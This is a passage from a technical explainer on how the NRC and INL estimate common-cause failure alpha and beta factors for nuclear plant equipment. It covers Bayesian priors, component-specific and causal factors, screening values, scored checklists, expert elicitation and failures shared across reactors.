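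For groups of four, the largest change came between the first two priors, when the mean α_4 fell by 80% while the mean α_2 for pairs fell by 34%. In the same update, INL lowered the maximum ρ to 0.50, so each failed pair implied far fewer quadruple failures. The lower maximum did not affect the estimate for pairs, which requires only mapping down.

The last two priors follow nearly the same seven steps, but the average rose from 0.0175 to 0.0205 even though common-cause events fell from about 29 a year to 14. Independent failures also became about a third less frequent. The selection of events seems to have changed too. The white paper lists 43 partial events in groups of sixteen for 1995–2005, while the later data contain only 14 for 1997–2015. The exclusion of setpoint failures may explain this drop, since they affect safety valves, which plants often have in large sets. The estimates are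 based on only about 38 and 62 joint failures, so chance alone could explain the difference between the averages.

The best evidence of real improvement comes from separate tables in the INL updates that cover only failures on demand, such as pumps that do not start. The average α_2 for pairs was 0.035 for 1991–2007 and 0.027 for 1997–2009. Common-cause events fell from 375 to 97, proportionally much more than independent failures, which fell from 5,722 to about 2,447. Even this comparison is confounded, because the industry changed its failure-reporting system in 1997. Applying a fixed procedure to one version of the database, period by period, would better separate real improvement from other effects.

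### Reconstructing an undocumented calculation

The priors affected published estimates for about twenty years before outsiders could read how INL had built them. INL first sent an internal report only to the NRC. Ma and colleagues then described the steps at a conference in 2018, and a public version of the report followed in 2021.

They also discovered that the software used a fixed table of the 2005 priors, although INL printed the 2007 priors in every update from 2007 to 2015. For equipment with no failures of its own, the estimate of α_2 would have been 0.0406 instead of 0.0257, an error on the cautious side. With a longer record, the difference almost disappears. For the diesel generators that failed to start, the two priors give 0.0091 and 0.0089.

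Ma and colleagues conclude that the mismatch affected the 2007 update and all later ones, but the printed tables suggest that it started slightly later. Each table gives the posterior and the maximum likelihood estimate from the data alone, so subtracting the right prior from the posterior should reproduce that estimate. For failures on demand, only the 2007 prior reproduces the estimate in the 2007 update, while the 2009 table requires the 2005 prior. At least some of the 2007 estimates therefore used the correct prior.

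The curve in step 3 caused more trouble. Ma and colleagues could not reproduce the white paper's fitted values in MATLAB, a mathematics program, even with the standard function for this kind of regression,

ln[P / (1 − P)] = a + bm,

where P is the probability that a common-cause event in a group of size m is complete, and a and b are constants to fit, unrelated to the prior's pseudo-counts. But the white paper's values do follow this function. Its left-hand side, the log odds, falls by 0.49 with each extra component. The values also meet the two conditions for a maximum likelihood fit. They add up to 32 complete failures, the number observed, and the total number of components in those failures matches the observed total of 91. MATLAB may have fitted the fractions by least squares, giving a group size with one event as much influence as a size with eighty.

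Ma and colleagues used a different function instead, at Atwood's suggestion:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = a + b(1 − e^(−m)).

The published probabilities don't fit this equation, but they do fit it without the logarithm. For 1997–2015, the odds P / (1 − P) equal 0.077 + 7.14e^(−m), which gives the published value of 0.5105 for pairs. Omitting the logarithm would also explain the negative probabilities reported for large groups with environmental causes. The printed equation can't produce negative probabilities for any values of a and b.

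The error in the published curve makes little difference to the generic estimate for pairs. Fitting the standard function to the 1997–2015 data by maximum likelihood gives about 26.5 complete failures in pairs and an α_2 of 0.0190, compared with 31.1 and 0.0205 from the published curve. The standard function also keeps the total at the observed 56, whereas the published curve raises it to 62.1.

The white paper is also inconsistent about the number of independent failures for groups of three. An intermediate table lists 1,077, but the final calculation uses 3,035. Only 3,035 agrees with the figure for pairs. Using 1,077 would have made α_3 about two and a half times as large.

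### The authors' doubts

Ma and colleagues question whether one prior should serve every kind of equipment. The pooled events listed in their conference paper include grass that clogged cooling water intakes, loose connections on battery chargers, and four valves that opened without a command. Atwood concluded from the data that component types have quite different alpha factors and need separate analysis. An average over all types may describe none of them well, and the constrained noninformative prior does not measure how much they vary.

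Ma and colleagues warn that combining records from staggered and non-staggered testing of the same type of valve gives a result that is wrong for both test schedules.

As remedies, they propose publishing the process so that outside experts can criticise it, and reviewing the regression and the average group size. They also describe an NRC proposal for a sensitivity study of three component groups, one each with sparse, moderate and plentiful data. The study would combine each group's data with three different priors, and analysts would then put the resulting alpha factors into plant models to see whether the choice of prior changes a decision. INL has since worked on this question.

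The white paper advises merging similar categories when there are too few events for a meaningful estimate, but Atwood's finding is a reason to split them. Splitting removes the error from treating unlike equipment as alike, but leaves fewer events for estimating each prior. According to Ma and colleagues, INL will use component-specific priors in its next update, although the number of new events is still falling.

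## Updating the prior, and what the choice of comparison data changes

To estimate the parameters for one kind of equipment, the analyst updates a generic prior with that equipment's own failures. The estimate depends on how many failures there are and which ones the analyst includes.

This example uses the prior for pairs from the NRC's 2010 white paper, a beta distribution with 0.473 joint pseudo-counts and 26.61 single pseudo-counts. Its mean α_2 is therefore 0.473 / 27.08, or 0.0175. Three short records change the prior as follows.

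| Record | α_2 from the record alone | Posterior mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures yet | none | 0.0175 | 0.068 |
| 5 failure events, none joint | 0 | 0.0147 | 0.057 |
| 100 failure events, none joint | 0 | 0.0037 | 0.015 |
| 20 failure events, 1 joint | 0.05 | 0.031 | 0.081 |

Five single failures should barely change the estimate, and they do barely change it, because if α_2 were exactly 0.0175, five failure events would all be single 92% of the time. With the same α_2, 100 failure events would all be single only about one time in six, so that result would be much stronger evidence that α_2 is lower.

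One joint failure raises the mean far more than one single failure lowers it, because it roughly triples the joint pseudo-count, from 0.47 to 1.47. It would then take about 56 single failures to bring the mean back down to 0.0175.

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed fraction. With N failure events, the prior's weight is 27.1 / (27.1 + N), which is 84% for 5 events, 58% for 20 and 21% for 100.

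### Motor-driven pumps that fail to start

Ma and colleagues update the prior for motor-driven pumps using failures to start from 1997–2015 in all plant systems. After conversion to pairs, the record contains 7.25 joint failures and 455.2 single ones, so the data alone give an α_2 of 0.0157. The 2005 prior, which the software was still using, adds 0.43 joint failures and 10.2 single ones. The posterior mean is 7.69 / 473.1, or 0.0162, with a 90% range of about 0.008 to 0.027.

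The choice of prior hardly matters with this much data. The NRC's generic priors since 1998 have means from 0.0175 to 0.047, but the posterior mean for these pumps would be between 0.0158 and 0.0163 with any of them.

The record for 2006–2020 is much smaller. *Developing Component-Specific Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Zhang, Atwood and Ma, 2023) lists 1.35 joint failures and 144.9 single ones for the same kind of pump, again converted to pairs. The data alone give an estimate of 0.0092, and using the latest generic prior raises it to 0.0107. That is a third lower than the estimate from the longer record, but it is weak evidence of improvement. At the older rate of 0.0157, 146 failure events would include 2.3 joint failures on average, so a count of 1.35 is not unusual.

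### Broad and narrow pools

An analyst estimating α_2 for the auxiliary feedwater pumps at one plant could use failures of those pumps only, of all motor-driven pumps, or of all equipment. A broader pool has more failures, but more of them come from equipment that may behave differently.

The average α_2 across all equipment is 0.0205, while Zhang and colleagues' average for pumps is 0.0112. If the pump figure is right, using the general average for pumps gives an error of 0.0093. Using only pump failures avoids that error but introduces chance error. By a rough calculation, the typical chance error falls below 0.0093 only after about 130 failure events, and few narrow categories have that many.

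When there are few failure events, a single joint failure can raise the estimate of α_2 substantially. For auxiliary feedwater pumps, Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply one joint failure among about 17 failure events in 2006–2020, which gives an α_2 of 0.058 from the data alone. Updating the generic prior with these data gives 0.0365, more than three times the estimate for all motor-driven pumps.

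These pumps may be more prone to joint failure, but chance is also a good explanation. If their true α_2 were 0.0107, a record of 17 failure events would still include a joint failure about one time in six. Ma and Kvarfordt publish separate estimates for motor-driven pumps in at least seven systems, so it would not be surprising for one of them to look this bad by chance. Most of the pooled record's 1.35 presumably comes from the same joint failure.

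Wishart and colleagues would drop estimates for individual systems from future data sets. They argue that splitting a short record makes the result depend more on coders' judgements, on mapping up and on the choice of prior.

A broad pool can also mislead when a plant has deliberately made its equipment diverse. The NRC pools diesel generator failures across manufacturers and acknowledges that the resulting estimates may be too high for a plant whose redundant generators have significantly different designs, since a design flaw in one might not exist in the other. But the generators usually still share an environment and maintenance practices, so the NRC considers the grouping justifiable in most cases. It suggests varying the assumption to see how much it affects the results.

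### A prior for each type of component

INL's component-specific priors are a compromise between pooling all events together and pooling each system's events separately. Zhang and colleagues divided the 1997–2015 events into pumps, valves, strainers, generators and everything else, then built a prior for each group using the same procedure as for the generic prior. They grouped the less common equipment together because small categories would not support statistically valid conclusions.

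They summarise the prior means as about 40–70% below the generic means for pumps, generators and "other" equipment, and 20–100% above them for valves. They describe the strainer means as two to three times higher, but the printed values for groups of two to four components are 3.5 to 4.7 times the generic means.

The table shows how the new priors change α_2 for pairs, before and after an update with the 2006–2020 record.

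| Component type | Prior mean | Change from generic prior | Equipment and failure | Change in posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps | 0.0112 | −45% | All motor-driven pumps, fail to start | −10% |
| Pumps | 0.0112 | −45% | Auxiliary feedwater pumps, fail to start | −33% |
| Generators | 0.0079 | −61% | Diesel generators, fail to start | −17% |
| Valves | 0.0354 | +73% | Motor-operated valves, fail to open or close | +2% |
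| Valves | 0.0354 | +73% | Safety valves, fail to open | +69% |
| Strainers | 0.0968 | +372% | Travelling screens, plug | +86% |
| Other | 0.0093 | −54% | Batteries, fail to operate | −43% |

The differences shrink after updating because both calculations add the same failures. They shrink most for motor-operated valves, which have about 175 failure events, and hardly at all for safety valves, which have less than one after conversion to pairs.

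Sometimes the prior with the higher mean gives the lower posterior mean. For triple failures in groups of three motor-operated valves, the valve prior's mean is 39% higher than the generic prior's, but its posterior mean is 9% lower. The record appears to contain no triple failures, so the numerator of the posterior mean comes entirely from the prior. The generic prior contributes about 0.28 of a triple failure, compared with 0.23 from the valve prior. Because the denominator includes about 260 real failure events, this small difference affects the posterior mean more than the difference between the prior means does.

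Travelling screens, the moving mesh that keeps debris out of the cooling water, are the clearest case for separate priors. The published means imply about 5.5 joint failures among 18 failure events, or a fraction of 0.31 from the data alone. The generic prior carries more weight than these 18 events and roughly halves the estimate, to 0.146, because it reflects pumps, valves and batteries, which seldom fail together. Their record has little bearing on how often seaweed clogs several screens at once. The strainer prior carries less weight than four events and gives 0.271.

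Zhang and colleagues' comparison tables are the better source for these results, because four of their nine tables of individual results (those for screens, batteries and both diesel generator failure modes) repeat the priors under the heading of posteriors. For example, the table for travelling screens lists 0.0968 as the posterior, but the updated value is 0.271.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of counting lethal shocks directly instead of including them in the fitted curve for complete failures. INL had expected little effect because there are so few of these events. The new study found four, all in pairs. Counting them directly did not change the estimates for pairs. It raised some estimates for groups of three and four by about 20–40%, and some for larger groups by up to several orders of magnitude. Each curve was fitted to only about two to four usable data points.

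Another weakness is that the priors and the record share some events. INL built the priors from 1997–2015 data and updates them with 2006–2020 data, so a pump failure in 2010 is counted in both. The overlap matters more for a pump prior than for a generic one, because a pump prior uses only pump failures. The pump prior's low weight, equivalent to about 43 failure events, limits the double counting but doesn't remove it.

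### After one pump has failed

Plant models require an estimate of how often two pumps will fail together. But an inspector often starts from a pump that has already failed. Suppose pump A did not start, and the NRC has traced the failure to poor maintenance. To decide how serious the lapse was, the NRC has to estimate how likely pump B was to fail from the same cause. The NRC calls this kind of study an event and condition assessment.

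For a pair of pumps, the staggered formula gives the probability that B has failed with A as Q_2 / Q_T, which equals α_2. With the generic prior and the 2006–2020 record, that is 0.0107, or about 1%, compared with 0.1% if the two pumps were independent.

The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) explains why the agency defines the shared cause broadly. In its example, valve A fails because poor control of procedures led to a wrong limit switch setting. The plant owner checks valve B and finds its switch set correctly. The NRC still treats B as more likely to have failed, because the same poor control could have led someone to install B's packing wrongly or set the wrong torque.

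The NRC also gives no credit if B passes a test after A has failed, whereas Bäckström and colleagues let the analyst return to the ordinary failure probability once B has passed. Their advice suits a plant operator who wants to know the risk today. The NRC is judging how much danger the lapse created, and B's success may have been luck. If the NRC treated every success as certain, any event that ended without core damage would have a calculated risk of zero.

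Industry analysts object to the use of an ordinary alpha factor here. It averages over failures from every cause, including causes that had nothing to do with the event. Ma, Knudsen and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment*, looked for a model that would meet this objection, and the result was the causal alpha factor, which uses only failures with one kind of cause. For cause i,

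α_k,i = n_k,i / n_t,i,

where n_k,i is the number of events in which that cause failed k components, and n_t,i is the number of failure events it caused in all. The ordinary alpha factor is the average of the causal ones, with each cause weighted by its share of all failure events:

α_k = Σ γ_i α_k,i, where γ_i = n_t,i / n_t.

The model that Ma and colleagues started from divides failures by coupling factor, so the analyst can leave out any coupling that the plant's components don't share. Suppose a fifth of pump failures could spread through a shared room, with an α_2 of 0.04, and the rest only through shared maintenance, with an α_2 of 0.01. The overall α_2 is 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.016. If the plant keeps its pumps in separate rooms, the first term drops out, leaving 0.008. INL's current version divides failures by cause instead, because the database supports that division.

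### Why several causes can exceed the total

For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues compare the overall α_2 of 0.0107 with causal values of 0.0152 for design, 0.0347 for environment and 0.0194 for human causes. Three of the five causal values can exceed the overall value because they are not parts that add up to it.

The values of α_2 for individual causes don't add up to the overall α_2 because each has its own denominator. Suppose 1,000 pump failures include 10 joint ones, so the overall α_2 is 0.01. If the environment caused 100 of the failures, 4 of them joint, α_2 for that cause is 0.04. The other 900 failures include 6 joint ones, so their α_2 is 0.0067. The overall value lies between the two, much closer to that of the larger group.

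In the real pump data, the overall α_2 of 0.0107 is likewise a weighted average of the values for each cause group. Since the values for design, environment and human causes are all above 0.0107, those for component and "other" causes must average below it. These two groups must also account for at least about 30% of the failures, or the overall value could not be so low. A low value makes sense for component causes, since a worn bearing in one pump need not mean a worn bearing in the next. The "other" group includes failures of unknown cause, whose very low α_2 may come from the way coders describe single failures.

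After a Bayesian update, the weighted average no longer matches the total exactly, because each cause has its own prior and pseudo-counts. INL restores the match by multiplying all five causal values by the same factor. To bring a weighted average of 0.0125 down to the total of 0.0107, for instance, INL would multiply each value by 0.0107 / 0.0125, or about 0.86.

The priors probably explain much of the difference between causes. The pump record has only 1.35 joint failures to divide among five causes, too few to show that one cause spreads more readily than another. The causal priors already differ in the same general way. According to Ma and colleagues, the environment priors are two to three times higher than the generic ones and the design priors are 40–80% higher, while the component priors are about 50% lower and the "other" priors about 80% lower. The human priors are up to 25% lower,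 so the human value for these pumps may reflect a generic figure of around 0.02 more than the pump record.

The causal values may still be closer to the truth for an event with a known cause, but the analyst has to choose the right one. For the pump with the unsealed control cabinet, the database would normally list humidity, an environment cause, but the NRC would be assessing the maintenance lapse, a human cause. The chance that the second pump had also failed is 3.5% with the environment value and 1.9% with the human one. An analyst can more easily choose the wrong value because the database and the NRC's assessments both use the term "proximate cause", which in an assessment means the plant owner's lapse rather than the physical condition. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the two proximate causes often don't align well.

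### The case against causal alpha factors

Wishart and colleagues found that about a quarter of the entries in INL's causal data set have an error factor above 20. About 13% have an error factor above 100, 10% above 1,000 and 5% above 10,000. They regard a parameter with an error factor above 20 as generally undetermined, and would remove such entries from future data sets. If a plant model needs one of these parameters, they would ask experts to estimate it.

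An error factor is the 95th percentile divided by the median, and it is about 9 for the 2010 prior for pairs. For small alpha factors, an error factor above 20 means that the distribution is based on the equivalent of less than about 0.3 joint failures, including the prior's contribution. So Wishart and colleagues are right that these entries contain almost no information about joint failures.

The error factor can be very large even when the true value is unlikely to be far above the mean. INL's pump prior for the failure of all four pumps in a group has a joint pseudo-count of 0.18. Its median is about 0.00007 and its 95th percentile about 0.005, which gives an error factor of about 70. But its mean is 0.00095, so the 95th percentile is only about five times the mean. Most of the spread is among very small values, which matters little to a risk calculation that uses the mean. The example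 also shows that a limit of 20 on the error factor would exclude some component-specific values, unless the equipment's record contained joint failures.

Wishart and colleagues argue that failures from extreme environmental stress should be modelled as consequences of the initiating event. This argument is harder to dismiss, because a single average cannot represent the link between the event and the failures. Suppose storms cause 1% of reactor shutdowns, and both of a plant's screens clog in a tenth of those storms but at no other time. The average chance of losing both screens is then one in a thousand per shutdown. A model that applies this average to every shutdown makes the risk a hundred times too low in a storm, and includes a risk that doesn't exist after a shutdown caused by an electrical fault.

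Extreme environmental events, such as storms, also distort causal alpha factors for other equipment. INL's environmental cause group combines extreme stress with ordinary heat, vibration and foreign material inside equipment, so a few storms can raise the factor an analyst uses for a pump in a hot room. Wishart and colleagues suggest replacing INL's five cause groups with four: design, component, maintenance and operations. They would count ordinary environmental stress as a component cause and exclude extreme stress from the common-cause calculation.

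INL also advises against using causal alpha factors for now, mainly for a different reason. A causal prior is specific to a cause but pools dissimilar equipment and failure modes, whereas a component-specific prior pools different causes. INL cannot easily separate the data both ways, because dividing the 268 events from 1997–2015 among five causes and five component types would leave an average of only about 11 events per combination. Ma and colleagues judge that mixed equipment and badly matched causes create more uncertainty than pooling causes does, so they recommend component-specific priors for both plant models and event assessments. The NRC may still use causal alpha factors in event assessments but currently plans no further research on them.

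Hunter, Ng and colleagues described a more open position in *Research Activities Associated with the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2023), when the NRC and INL were still developing the causal method for possible use in such assessments. The NRC's handbook for its analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), has separate entries for generic, component-specific and causal parameters.

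### A prior that counts for more as failures become rarer

The estimates from 2006–2020 are still the latest. The NRC's *Reactor Operational Experience Results and Databases* page lists an update with data through 2025 for around 2026, and Ma and colleagues still described it as planned in July 2026. The update will cover 2011–2025 and use component-specific priors. INL does not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

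The new priors will probably have more influence than the old ones. In the 1997–2015 update for motor-driven pumps, the prior supplied 2% of the failure events and 6% of the joint failures. With the 2006–2020 record and the pump prior, those shares are 23% and 26%.

If the next record has half as many failure events, about 73 after conversion to pairs, the pump prior will supply 37% of the total. The posterior mean will be 0.004 if the record contains no joint failure and 0.013 if it contains one, so a coder's decision about whether to count a single event could triple the estimate.

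A heavier prior makes the estimate more stable but also ties it more closely to older events. INL built the current component-specific priors from failures in 1997–2015. If joint failures have since become rarer relative to single ones, those priors will keep new estimates too high, and the error will shrink slowly because there are few recent failures to correct it.

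## Setting a value when no relevant failures have been recorded

A record of 100 single failures and no joint ones is still evidence about α_2, and updating the prior takes it into account. Some equipment has no record of relevant failures, because the design is new, only a handful of plants own it, or nobody has collected the data. The posterior is then the same as the prior, so the estimate depends entirely on how the analyst chose the prior.

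### Screening values

An analyst can begin with a value that is probably too high and check whether it affects the result. In the IAEA guide's procedure, the analyst assigns each group of similar redundant components a beta factor of 0.1, solves the fault trees, and looks at the most probable combinations of failures that would lead to core damage. A component group that appears in one of these combinations is a candidate for detailed study. If all the combinations are about equally probable, a better estimate for one of them may change the result little. The guide recommends that analysts study pumps, motor-operated valves, diesel generators and a few other types in reasonable detail whatever the screening shows.

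For the two emergency pumps, a beta factor of 0.1 puts the chance of losing both at one in ten thousand per demand. If the plant needs them once in a thousand years, and everything else in the model adds up to one core damage accident in 100,000 years, losing both pumps adds one accident in ten million years, or 1%. Even a beta factor of 0.3 would add only 3%, so the analyst can keep the rough figure. If the plant needed the pumps once a decade and had no other way to cool the core, a beta factor of 0.1 would double the estimated accident frequency, and the analyst would need a better estimate of the beta factor.

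Screening works only if the screening value is high enough. A value of 0.1 is high enough for pairs of most American components, because the generic prior implies a beta factor of 2% or 4%, depending on the test schedule. For strainers, however, INL's own prior implies 10% or 18%. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and suggested beta factors of 11% to 20% for valves, dampers, detectors and transmitters. A screening value of 0.1 would be too low for every equipment group they studied.

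Screening also misses any dependence that the analyst left out of the model. The IAEA guide treats fully diverse components as immune to common-cause failure, though it warns that different machines can contain identical parts. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* reports a 1998 case in which faulty packing, the material that seals a pump's shaft, affected both motor-driven and turbine-driven feedwater pumps at one plant. The NRC still advises against modelling such failures explicitly, because the data are limited, and asks analysts to treat the omission as an uncertainty. Omitting these failures sets their probability to zero in the calculation, which is certainly too low.

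### Scored checklists

An analyst can use a checklist to derive the beta factor from features of the system. For Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors, the normal approach is the Unified Partial Method, which Rowlands and El-Shanawany (2014) describe in *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models*. The analyst rates the system on eight factors from A (poor) to E (ideal) and looks up a fixed score for each rating. The beta factor is the sum of the scores divided by a constant.

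*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) gives a version of the scores for hardware, with a constant of 51,000. The table below applies them to the two emergency pumps, using invented ratings for identical pumps in one room. "Understanding" covers how complex and familiar the equipment is, and "analysis" covers whether anyone has formally studied how its components could fail together.

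| Factor | Score for A | Score for E | The pumps' rating | The pumps' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and diversity | 1,800 | 6 | A | 1,800 |
| Separation | 2,400 | 8 | A | 2,400 |
| Understanding | 1,800 | 6 | C | 104 |
| Analysis | 1,800 | 6 | C | 104 |
| Operator interaction | 3,000 | 10 | B | 721 |
| Safety culture | 1,500 | 5 | C | 87 |
| Environmental control | 1,800 | 6 | C | 104 |
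| Environmental testing | 1,200 | 4 | C | 69 |
| Total | 15,300 | 51 | | 5,389 |

The beta factor is 5,389 / 51,000, or 0.106. If a wall between the pumps raised the separation rating to D, the separation score would fall from 2,400 to 33 and the beta factor to 0.059. Each full step up the scale divides the score by about four, so going from A to B on separation lowers the beta factor by 0.036, while going from D to E lowers it by only 0.0005.

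Because the scores add, an improvement in one defence changes the total by the same amount whatever the state of the others. If the pumps' control cabinets had permanent seals, steam could not harm them and a wall would do less good, but adding the wall would change the score just as much. One poor rating also keeps the beta factor above a minimum, however good the other ratings are. A system rated A (poor) for separation and E (good) for everything else gets a beta factor of 0.048.

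Shorthill and colleagues describe an older method that has the opposite fault. It calculates the beta factor by multiplying 19 partial scores between zero and one. If 18 defences score 0.99 (almost worthless) and one scores 0.1, the product is 0.083. The single good defence cuts the beta factor tenfold, even though some causes of failure may bypass it. Shorthill and colleagues prefer the additive method because multiplication may underpredict shared failures.

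The additive method was also a basis for the checklist in IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and programmable safety systems. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, describes the checklist's 37 scored questions, which cover eight kinds of defence. The checklist is in an annex that offers guidance rather than requirements, and it applies only to hardware.

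BetaPlus, a successor to the Unified Partial Method, uses similar questions. *Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model*, Appendix 10 of *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, lists maximum scores of 85 in one column and 55 in another for programmable channels on separate circuit boards, and 95 and 65 for channels in separate rooms or buildings. The analyst can award any percentage of the maximum, which leaves more room for judgement than a choice of letters. It is hard to see why separate buildings should earn only ten points more in each column than separate boards, since a fire could easily destroy every board in one cabinet.

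### Where the scores come from

Rowlands and El-Shanawany report that the weights in the Unified Partial Method came from analysing electrical systems and talking with engineers, which leaves the method "largely divorced from real operational experience". According to Shorthill and colleagues, the method's designers chose the ends of the scale, 0.001 and 0.3, to match published values for dependent failures. Engineers' opinions therefore determine where a particular system falls within a range set by the literature.

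The method also ignores changes over time and differences between running and standby equipment. Rowlands and El-Shanawany cite one comparison in which it gave much higher joint failure probabilities than the multiple Greek letter model did with plant data. Another comparison, based on diesel generators and similar systems, concluded that three of the eight weights might need adjusting. The invented ratings for the two pumps also give a higher value, 0.106, which is several times what the American generic prior implies for a pair.

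The oil and gas study found that earlier estimates had been too low. The industry's handbook gave beta factors of 5% to 7%, and Hauge and colleagues say such figures generally came from expert judgement and nuclear data. Of the 795 dangerous failures in the notifications that automatic monitoring had missed, 211 (27%) belonged to common-cause events. The study's suggested values are about half the raw fractions for most equipment, but still two to four times the handbook's. Some reduction makes sense because a fault that affects five of several hundred gas detectors counts as a common-cause event even though it leaves most pairs of detectors unaffected.

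Hauge and colleagues also wrote new checklists, which analysts use to adjust the average for each type of equipment to conditions at one installation. The analyst then has to judge only how the installation differs from the average. The adjustment may still be large, because some installations had no common-cause events in certain equipment groups while others had a very high proportion.

### Borrowing from similar equipment

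EDF Energy, which operates the British gas-cooled reactors, commissioned a study of whether alpha factors could replace the checklist. The reactors share some component types with water-cooled plants, but many of their other component types do not appear in the American or international databases. The fleet is also small, and in preliminary results for several component types, the estimates of α_3 and every higher alpha factor from its own record were zero.

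Rowlands and El-Shanawany describe one option, which is to use the NRC's generic prior without updating it. The NRC offers generic values for equipment that has no suitable data, and uses them itself for the extra diesel generators that some plants keep for a total loss of power. An analyst who uses them assumes that the unlisted component resembles an average of American pumps, valves, strainers and generators. INL's component-specific means for pairs of components range from 0.008 for generators to 0.097 for strainers, so the average of 0.0205 could easily be wrong by a factor of two to five.

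Alternatively, the analyst can combine the plant's few failures with a prior meant to express ignorance. Rowlands and El-Shanawany use an invented record for a group of four components, with 11 single failures, two double, one triple and no quadruple. Their flat prior adds one pseudo-count for each event size, so α_4 is 1/18, or 0.056. INL's generic prior for groups of four has a mean α_4 of 0.0025 and the weight of 93 events, and combining it with the same record gives 0.0022. The flat prior therefore makes the loss of all four components about 25 times as likely as the generic prior does, although it appears to assume less.

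They also try a simpler calculation, with a separate prior for each alpha factor. The four means add up to 1.125 instead of 1, which they call a greater violation than expected and leave for further investigation. The excess arises because each separate prior adds one pseudo-count to its own event size and one to all the others together. Every denominator is therefore 16, while the four numerators add up to 18. The error shrinks with more data, but the method is meant for cases with very little data.

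A weakly informed prior is a compromise between these options. The analyst takes the distribution for similar equipment, usually raises its mean, and widens it so that a few new observations can move the estimate. *Evaluation of Weakly Informed Priors for FLEX Data* (Gentillon, Atwood and colleagues, 2020) reviewed one use of this method for the NRC. FLEX equipment consists of portable generators, pumps and compressors that American plants keep for external events more severe than the plants were designed for. The review covered draft estimates by the Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group of how often individual components fail to start or keep running. These are not common-cause parameters, but an analyst who borrows an alpha factor could make the same mistakes the review describes.

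When a type of portable equipment had fewer than 50 start attempts or 100 running hours, the owners' group took the failure rate of permanently installed equipment and multiplied it by four. For example, installed diesel-driven pumps fail to start 0.22% of the time, so the prior mean for one class of portable pump was 0.87%. The two pumps in that class, both at one site, had started on all 22 attempts. Updating the prior with these data lowered the estimate to 0.76%, which still mostly reflects the borrowed rate and the factor of four. The borrowed rate also came from centrifugal pumps, which work on a different principle from the portable positive displacement pumps.

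Gentillon and colleagues found no verifiable justification for the factor of four and suggested checking borrowed values against equipment with more data. Their summary of the FLEX record allows a rough check. Three classes of portable diesel equipment, each with more than 1,000 start attempts, had estimated failure probabilities about 8 to 11 times those of installed equipment. Portable combustion-turbine generators started more reliably than installed ones. A factor of four would therefore have been too low for the three diesel classes and too high for the turbine generators.

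The owners' group also used the FLEX failures twice. It chose how much to widen each prior by looking at the posterior, which already included those failures, and then presented that posterior as the result of updating an independent prior. Gentillon and colleagues called this dependence unacceptable. They also found an error in the conversion of means and variances into beta distributions, and judged the priors deficient for use in risk assessments at the time.

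The multiplier matters most when there are no data. Suppose an analyst uses INL's mean α_2 for pumps, 0.0112, for a new kind of compressor, and a colleague multiplies it by four to be safe. Before any failures are recorded, their estimates differ by the full factor of four. Both use constrained noninformative priors, so each prior is equivalent to slightly less than half a joint failure. After 20 single failures and no joint ones, their estimates are 0.008 and 0.015, which differ by only about a factor of two because the prior with the higher mean has less weight.

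### Asking experts

Wishart and colleagues recommend expert elicitation for parameters with an error factor above 20, but do not set out a procedure. One well-documented procedure is Roger Cooke's Classical Model. In the interview *Building on Foundations*, Cooke (2021) says that nuclear studies in the 1990s most influenced methods for eliciting dependence. Cooke and Goossens published a procedures guide for the European Union in 2000, which grew out of those studies.

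Analysts who use the Classical Model ask each expert for a median and a 90% range for every quantity they need. They mix in "seed" questions whose answers they know but the experts do not. Experts get more weight if their ranges contain the right answers about 90% of the time, especially if the ranges are also narrow. With ten seed questions, an expert who judges uncertainty well should capture about nine of the answers. Such an expert would capture seven or fewer about 7% of the time, but three or fewer only about once in 100,000 times, so someone who captures three gets almost no weight.

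To assess the dependence between two quantities, the analysts ask the expert how likely one is to be above its median if the other is. An answer of 0.5 means the expert sees no connection, and an answer of 1 means the expert thinks the two always go together. For pumps, the analysts can ask more directly how likely it is that pump B has failed to start if pump A has.

The weights mean little unless the seed questions resemble the real ones. An analyst could base seed questions on published alpha factors for well-documented equipment, but an expert who does well on diesel generators may still be wrong about a design that no plant has operated. Some specialists do not accept performance-based weights, and some procedures weight every expert equally. The oil and gas figures show the risk of judging beta factors without testing the experts first, since values based largely on judgement and on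 another industry's data were half or less of what the field study suggested.

### Failures shared between reactors

Reactors on the same site can sometimes use each other's diesel generators. Analysts modeling such a site need the probability that one cause disables generators at both reactors. Some NRC models have used single-reactor alpha factors for it.

To see whether these values were too high, the NRC searched 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021 for cases in which similar components failed at neighbouring reactors at about the same time. It found ten, three of them complete failures. Six involved strainers, which draw water from the same river or sea. The NRC concluded that coupling between reactors is usually weaker than coupling within a single reactor, and told its analysts to multiply the joint alpha factors by 0.1 until INL can estimate proper values. For four diesel generators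 at two reactors, this lowers the probability that all four stop running from 46 in a million to 4.6 in a million.

For generators, the factor of 0.1 rests on very little evidence. The database has ten common-cause events in which generators failed to keep running, and only one of those affected two reactors. If the true fraction were 0.3, a sample of ten would still contain at most one such event about 15% of the time. Extreme environmental conditions caused the one event, and INL excludes such events from its ordinary parameters.

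The fraction is probably too low for two reasons. The search could not identify cases in which one generator failed at each reactor, because neither failure would have counted as a common-cause event on its own. The comparison also includes events at single-reactor sites, where a failure across reactors was impossible. The NRC believes 0.1 is high enough for most equipment, but suggests 0.2 or more for battery chargers and for debris bypassing strainers. It also recommends testing how much the choice matters.

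The NRC also wants to remove overlapping component groups from its models because they can count the same failure more than once. One site's models placed five diesel generators in seven overlapping groups. The new guidance reduces these to one group in each reactor's model. INL was due to finish its review of events across reactors by the end of 2025, but in July 2026 Ma and colleagues still described the study as planned.

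### Digital control systems

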